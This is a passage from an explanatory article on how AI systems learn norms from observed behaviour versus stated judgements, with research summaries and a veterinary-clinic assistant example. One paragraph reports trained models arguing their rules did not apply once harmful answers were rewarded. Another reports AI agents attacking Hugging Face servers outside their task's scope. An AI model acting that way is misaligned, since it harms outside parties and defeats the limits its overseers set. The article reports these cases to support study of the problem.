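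A model that chooses a described action is still only answering a question, so this gap resembles the one between people's answers to "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" It doesn't show what a model would do with access to a company's email.

Most tests of models' moral competence have the same limitation. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested whether models, like Delphi, could give verdicts on cases. Fifty-two compared the answers with a supposedly correct standard, usually people's judgements. Only two let the model act in a changing situation, and only three tested whether it could identify when it needed more information.

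Nearly all the cases also came with the morally important facts already picked out. A test might describe a nurse who notices a colleague stealing medicine, but an AI agent in a hospital would have to spot the theft among thousands of stock records. Although 33 papers asked for justifications, none checked whether a justification was the model's real basis for its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that models understand morality far better than they act on it.

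Newer work with agents supports that conclusion. Khursheed and colleagues trained three models to follow the five rules. Before the researchers rewarded any rule-breaking, two of the three took harmful actions in simulated office work somewhat more often than the original model. After the researchers rewarded harmful answers, the trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards.

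This has also happened outside experiments. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, although the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task's scope.

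## When should a designer use behaviour, stated judgements or both?

Developers of language models mostly start from whatever people have written, but a designer building a system for one community can usually choose whether to collect behaviour, stated judgements or both. The best choice depends on what the system has to learn.

| Consideration | Observed behaviour | Stated judgements |
|---|---|---|
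| Cost | Cheap if records already exist, like Google Maps' 110 million trips, but slow if people have to give demonstrations | One person can answer many questions: 137 people worked on Delphi's largest source |
| Rare cases | Few or no records, for example of unavoidable crashes | A survey can ask about them directly, as the Moral Machine did |
| Prohibitions | Slow to learn, because people who obey leave no event to record | One sentence can state a prohibition |
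| Cultural fit | Shows local practice, such as eating with the right hand | Depends on asking local people: Delphi's mostly American sources missed this custom |
| Prejudice | Includes bias that people would disown, such as a manager's lower ratings for women | Includes bias that people hold openly or don't notice, such as favouring executives over homeless people |
| Insincerity | Acting often costs something, but people may act differently when watched | Words cost little: people said they would keep £1.53, and those who really faced the choice kept £12.52 |
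| Privacy | Can expose people who never agreed to take part | People can choose what to disclose |
| Ease of inspection | Somebody has to infer a rule before anyone can check it | People can read a stated rule before training starts |
| Generalisation | Leaves unclear which details mattered | Can name the details that matter, if both sides understand the words in the same way |

Some of the evidence on generalisation comes from comparing showing with telling. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people up for a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects. Each object's shape and colour determined its value, but the learner had to work out how. After each round, a teacher who could see the values either sent messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Only some teachers could also see the shapes and colours.

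When teachers saw what the learner saw, learners who got messages scored an average of 100 and those who watched demonstrations scored 98. When teachers didn't, learners who watched demonstrations still averaged 105, but those who got messages averaged only 59, the same as players with no teacher. Messages taught values more precisely when the teacher saw what the learner saw. Only learners who got those messages gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, while those who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles in general.

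An instruction to "dress respectfully" helps only someone who already knows what local people consider respectful. But demonstrations may not be enough for complicated norms. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), simulated agents taught each other better with demonstrations on easy tasks and with language on hard ones. Teaching through language was also less affected when the teacher was not very competent.

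How easily people can inspect a system depends on its model as well as its data. Delphi learned from rules that anyone can read, but people can't check its parameters by reading them.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan write that they would like robots to use all the information people constantly "leak" about what they want, down to how they line up their shoes at the door. The people being observed may object to this on privacy grounds.

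### How long it takes to see a prohibition

Suppose a veterinary clinic's receptionists could email bad test results to a pet's owner before the vet has phoned. If the clinic forbids this, a receptionist does it on 1% of occasions, and if the clinic allows it, on 10%. An observer who sees 30 occasions without such an email can compare the two explanations:

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{30}\approx 17$$

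The record favours "forbidden" by about 17 to 1, so an observer who began with even odds should now be about 95% sure. But if only one in 1,000 messages reports a bad result, the observer has to read about 30,000 messages to see 30 such cases. One remark from a receptionist, "We never email those before the vet has rung", would be equally strong evidence if receptionists were 17 times as likely to make it when the rule exists as when it doesn't.

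Learning from observation is even slower when people have little wish to do the forbidden thing. If receptionists would send the email on only 2% of occasions if it were allowed, it would take about 280 occasions to reach the same odds. Many of the most serious prohibitions, such as the one against poisoning a colleague, forbid things that few people want to do.

A single violation can also undo a lot of evidence. One email after the 30 occasions without one would reduce the odds from 17 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. The basic method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) permanently discards an obligation after one violation, so it is accurate only if nobody breaks the rules. An extended version counts how often people keep and break each possible rule, and accepts the rule if the ratio is high enough. Neither calculation includes people's reactions, although the same email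 would be evidence that the rule exists if the vet told the receptionist off.

People often have a view on whether a norm exists before they see anyone act. In the experiment in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants were often certain beforehand that a norm existed, because the scenarios used norms that are common in real life. A new employee likewise arrives knowing most of the workplace's prohibitions. A machine could get similar starting beliefs from what people have written.

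Physical traces of behaviour can sometimes reduce the time needed to observe people. Jeon and colleagues describe 2019 work by Shah and others in which a robot infers from an untrodden carpet that people avoid walking on it. The robot can infer this from a single look at the carpet, without watching people walk around it for weeks.

### One reward function for acts and statements

Reward-rational choice treats every act or statement as a choice that becomes more likely the higher its reward. To combine several pieces of evidence $c_1,\dots,c_n$, a machine starts with its belief $P(r)$ about the reward function and multiplies it by the probability of each choice:

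$$P(r\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i)))}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c)))}$$

As before, $C_i$ contains the options the person had, $\psi_i$ turns each option into a course of events, and $\beta_i$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Acts and statements can have different values of $\beta_i$.

For a statement, the options are the other things the person could have said. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and the robot can take this into account.

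Suppose a machine initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a group of cooks valuing sharing highly. It then observes that three of ten cooks share and nine of ten say people should. If the group values sharing highly, each cook shares with probability 0.4 and says people should with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7.

One reward function can account for both the acts and the statements. Suppose that passing an onion lowers the giver's reward by 2 units, and that the colleague's benefit adds 1.6 units if the group values sharing highly and 0.6 if it doesn't. A cook who shares bears that loss, but a cook who says that one should share doesn't, because he is only approving of a future in which somebody shares. With $\beta$ at 1 for acts and 1.4 for statements, the formula gives roughly the four probabilities above.

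The behaviour and the statements change the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^3\left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^7\approx 1.07 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^9\left(\frac{0.1}{0.3}\right)\approx 3.2$$

Together, the behaviour and the stated judgements give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a 77% probability, that the group values sharing highly. The behaviour adds almost nothing, because the observed rate of three in ten is halfway between the two rates the machine predicted.

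The result therefore depends heavily on whether the cooks were sincere. If 90% of cooks would say that one should share, regardless of their own values, the statements would leave the odds unchanged, and the probability would be only 52%. The nine answers can't show which assumption is right, so the designer would need other evidence, such as anonymous answers or answers from a group known not to share.

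Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the reward is known. Suppose eight of the nine cooks in favour were repeating the ninth. The machine would then have only two separate opinions, one for and one against. These give odds of 0.43, and the combined probability falls to 31%.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the assumption also fails when people can choose how to give feedback, because that choice is informative too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it may think a correction wouldn't be enough. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

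In simulated navigation tasks that tested which kind of feedback a robot should request, demonstrations were more useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

### Norms from a comic strip

Delphi-Hybrid added explicit rules to predicted verdicts but didn't use observed behaviour. Other systems have learned from stories. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus doesn't. They took 1,387 sentences from recent strips, removed the characters' names and trained models to identify proper behaviour. They chose stories because demonstrations take time to collect, generalise poorly and are a hard way to teach what not to do.

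The best model classified 90.8% of new sentences from the comic strip correctly, compared with 81.8% for 20 human participants. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74% on a 1920s book of plot ideas and 73% on science-fiction summaries. The 74% is less impressive because a different model matched it with answers that had almost no correlation with the correct labels (0.06), probably by nearly always choosing the more common label. The best model's correlation was 0.34 on the plot ideas, compared with 0.82 on the comic strip.

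Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the comic-strip classifier to steer agents in text-based worlds. In one world, set in a post office, agents earned points by stamping forms and lost the chance to score from one form each time they helped a customer. One agent estimated how useful each action was for its task, and the classifier's rating then made the action more or less likely. This agent helped much more often than the others, but it earned only about 40% of the highest score. When the researchers instead multiplied the task reward by the classifier's rating, the agent almost never helped, because helping earned no task reward and the product was therefore zero.

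On average, the classifier rated "annoy teammates" as more proper than improper, but walking north, south, east or west as more improper than proper. The post-office agent had to walk around to find forms, so the error about walking may partly explain the agent's low score. In another world, simply rewording the actions made an agent mix acceptable and unacceptable ways of stopping a bank robbery.

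Later work on the comic strip tries to improve the data. In *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, Al Nahian (2023) also trained models to identify the norm behind an action, which should make a verdict easier to check. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) argues for small, carefully chosen collections over large crowdsourced ones, though its first models could still be improved.

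### Demonstrations combined with questions

A system can also learn what each expert cares about from demonstrations and use stated judgements to settle the trade-offs. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) first used inverse reinforcement learning to turn each expert's demonstrations into a reward function. The agent then practised, with regular queries about which of two attempts was better, and the answers determined how much weight each reward received.

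In one test, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six lost people and fight a fire. It already had a reward for fighting the fire, and it learned from 50 demonstrations to rescue people.

| What the agent learned from | People saved, out of 6 | Steps spent on the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 50 demonstrations and 25 questions | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| 1,000 questions | 5.62 | 12.32 |

The comparison gives the combined method an advantage, because the other agent had to learn about the fire from the answers alone. The demonstrations and answers came from programs rather than people. In a separate test, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely when 10% of the answers were random, and real people may be at least that inconsistent.

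Another test included vases that broke if the agent stepped on them. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. The combined agent could learn to avoid them too, although it broke more of them when its delivery task had more weight. An agent trained only on comparisons failed to learn to avoid them in two of three versions of the task, perhaps because it rarely got to compare attempts that broke few vases. Demonstrations can therefore teach a prohibition if the demonstrators have frequent chances to violate it, as they did here with eight vases in each demonstration. The receptionists, by contrast, rarely had bad results to send.

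When the researchers gave answers that favoured breaking vases, the agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because neither of its learned rewards favoured breaking them. This protects norms that all the demonstrators share, whether they are good norms or prejudices.

Reward-rational choice is hard to apply to demonstrations because the denominator of its formula sums over everything the person could have done, which is usually far too much to calculate. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) address this with a program that uses only recorded behaviour, ranking good demonstrations above the agent's own attempts and bad demonstrations below them.

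In four simulated tasks, this worked better than the usual procedure of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. No mixture of data was best for every task. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, while the full mixture, including bad demonstrations, worked best in one where the agent had to avoid walking off a cliff. The results were noisy, but examples of what not to do may be especially useful where one mistake is disastrous.

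Language can also clarify a demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A curved path might mean that the user wanted to protect the laptop or that they liked curves. A language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Training then penalised the reward function if its output changed when an irrelevant number changed.

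The method did up to 15% better than an earlier one that also used instructions, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. If the user said only "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the robot should stay away from. It recovered the full meaning of such incomplete instructions 76.4% of the time. Clear instructions still produced more accurate marks, so a robot should probably ask what to avoid if it can. The method also worked on a real arm, but keeping away from a laptop is much simpler than being considerate to a colleague.

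### An assistant in an unfamiliar workplace

Suppose the veterinary clinic wants an AI assistant to book appointments, answer routine messages and reorder supplies. The assistant's language model has a lot of general information about offices but none about this clinic.

The designer starts with prohibitions, because learning them by observation would take too long. She asks the vets, the receptionists and the manager what the assistant must never do and why. She asks them separately so that they don't just repeat the manager's opinion. They mention the test results, and also that only a vet may order controlled drugs. She writes the rules and reasons in a list that everyone can correct. If people disagree, somebody has to decide whose view counts, since that can't be determined from the data.

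Next, with the staff's consent, the assistant reads the calendar and the clinic's messages for a month without acting. It has no access to private chats. It learns that nervous dogs get the last appointment of the morning, when the waiting room is empty. Nobody had mentioned this, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

The designer then asks why the two sources conflict. The staff say they answer every message the same day, but the log shows they do so 60% of the time. If they are too busy, the assistant should follow the stated rule, since it has the time. If they deliberately wait before answering owners who write ten times a day, the log is the better guide and the stated rule needs an exception.

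Some norms will remain uncertain. Oldenburg and Tan describe the option of following every norm whose probability is above a threshold, which they think may suit cases where violations do serious harm. If breaking a real rule would do ten times as much harm as obeying an imaginary one, the assistant should obey any rule with a probability above one in eleven. With such a low threshold, it will end up obeying some pointless rules, so the staff should review its list of rules every month.

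Observation is failing if the assistant learns rules that nobody recognises. It might never book surgery on Thursday afternoons because the surgeon was on leave during the month it watched. Another warning sign is that its predictions get worse when the manager is away, which suggests it has learned how people behave under supervision. Staff may also object when it copies them, for example by giving their friends the best Saturday appointments.

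Stated judgements are a poor guide to people's values if everybody gives the same answer in nearly the same words, or if a small change in the question reverses the answer. The designer should also be suspicious if people openly break a stated rule and nobody minds. The staff may also agree on a rule but disagree about the first real case. For example, they all say that urgent cases come first, but the receptionist means bleeding animals and the vet means any cat that hasn't eaten for two days. The designer should then ask them to sort some past appointments into urgent and not urgent.

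The two sources can also fail together. Suppose the receptionists take longer to answer owners with foreign names, and nobody has noticed. The assistant would learn the delay from the log, and no answer on the designer's list would contradict it. She could find the problem by comparing reply times between groups of owners, but only if she thought to do so, so she should also give owners a way to complain to someone other than the assistant.
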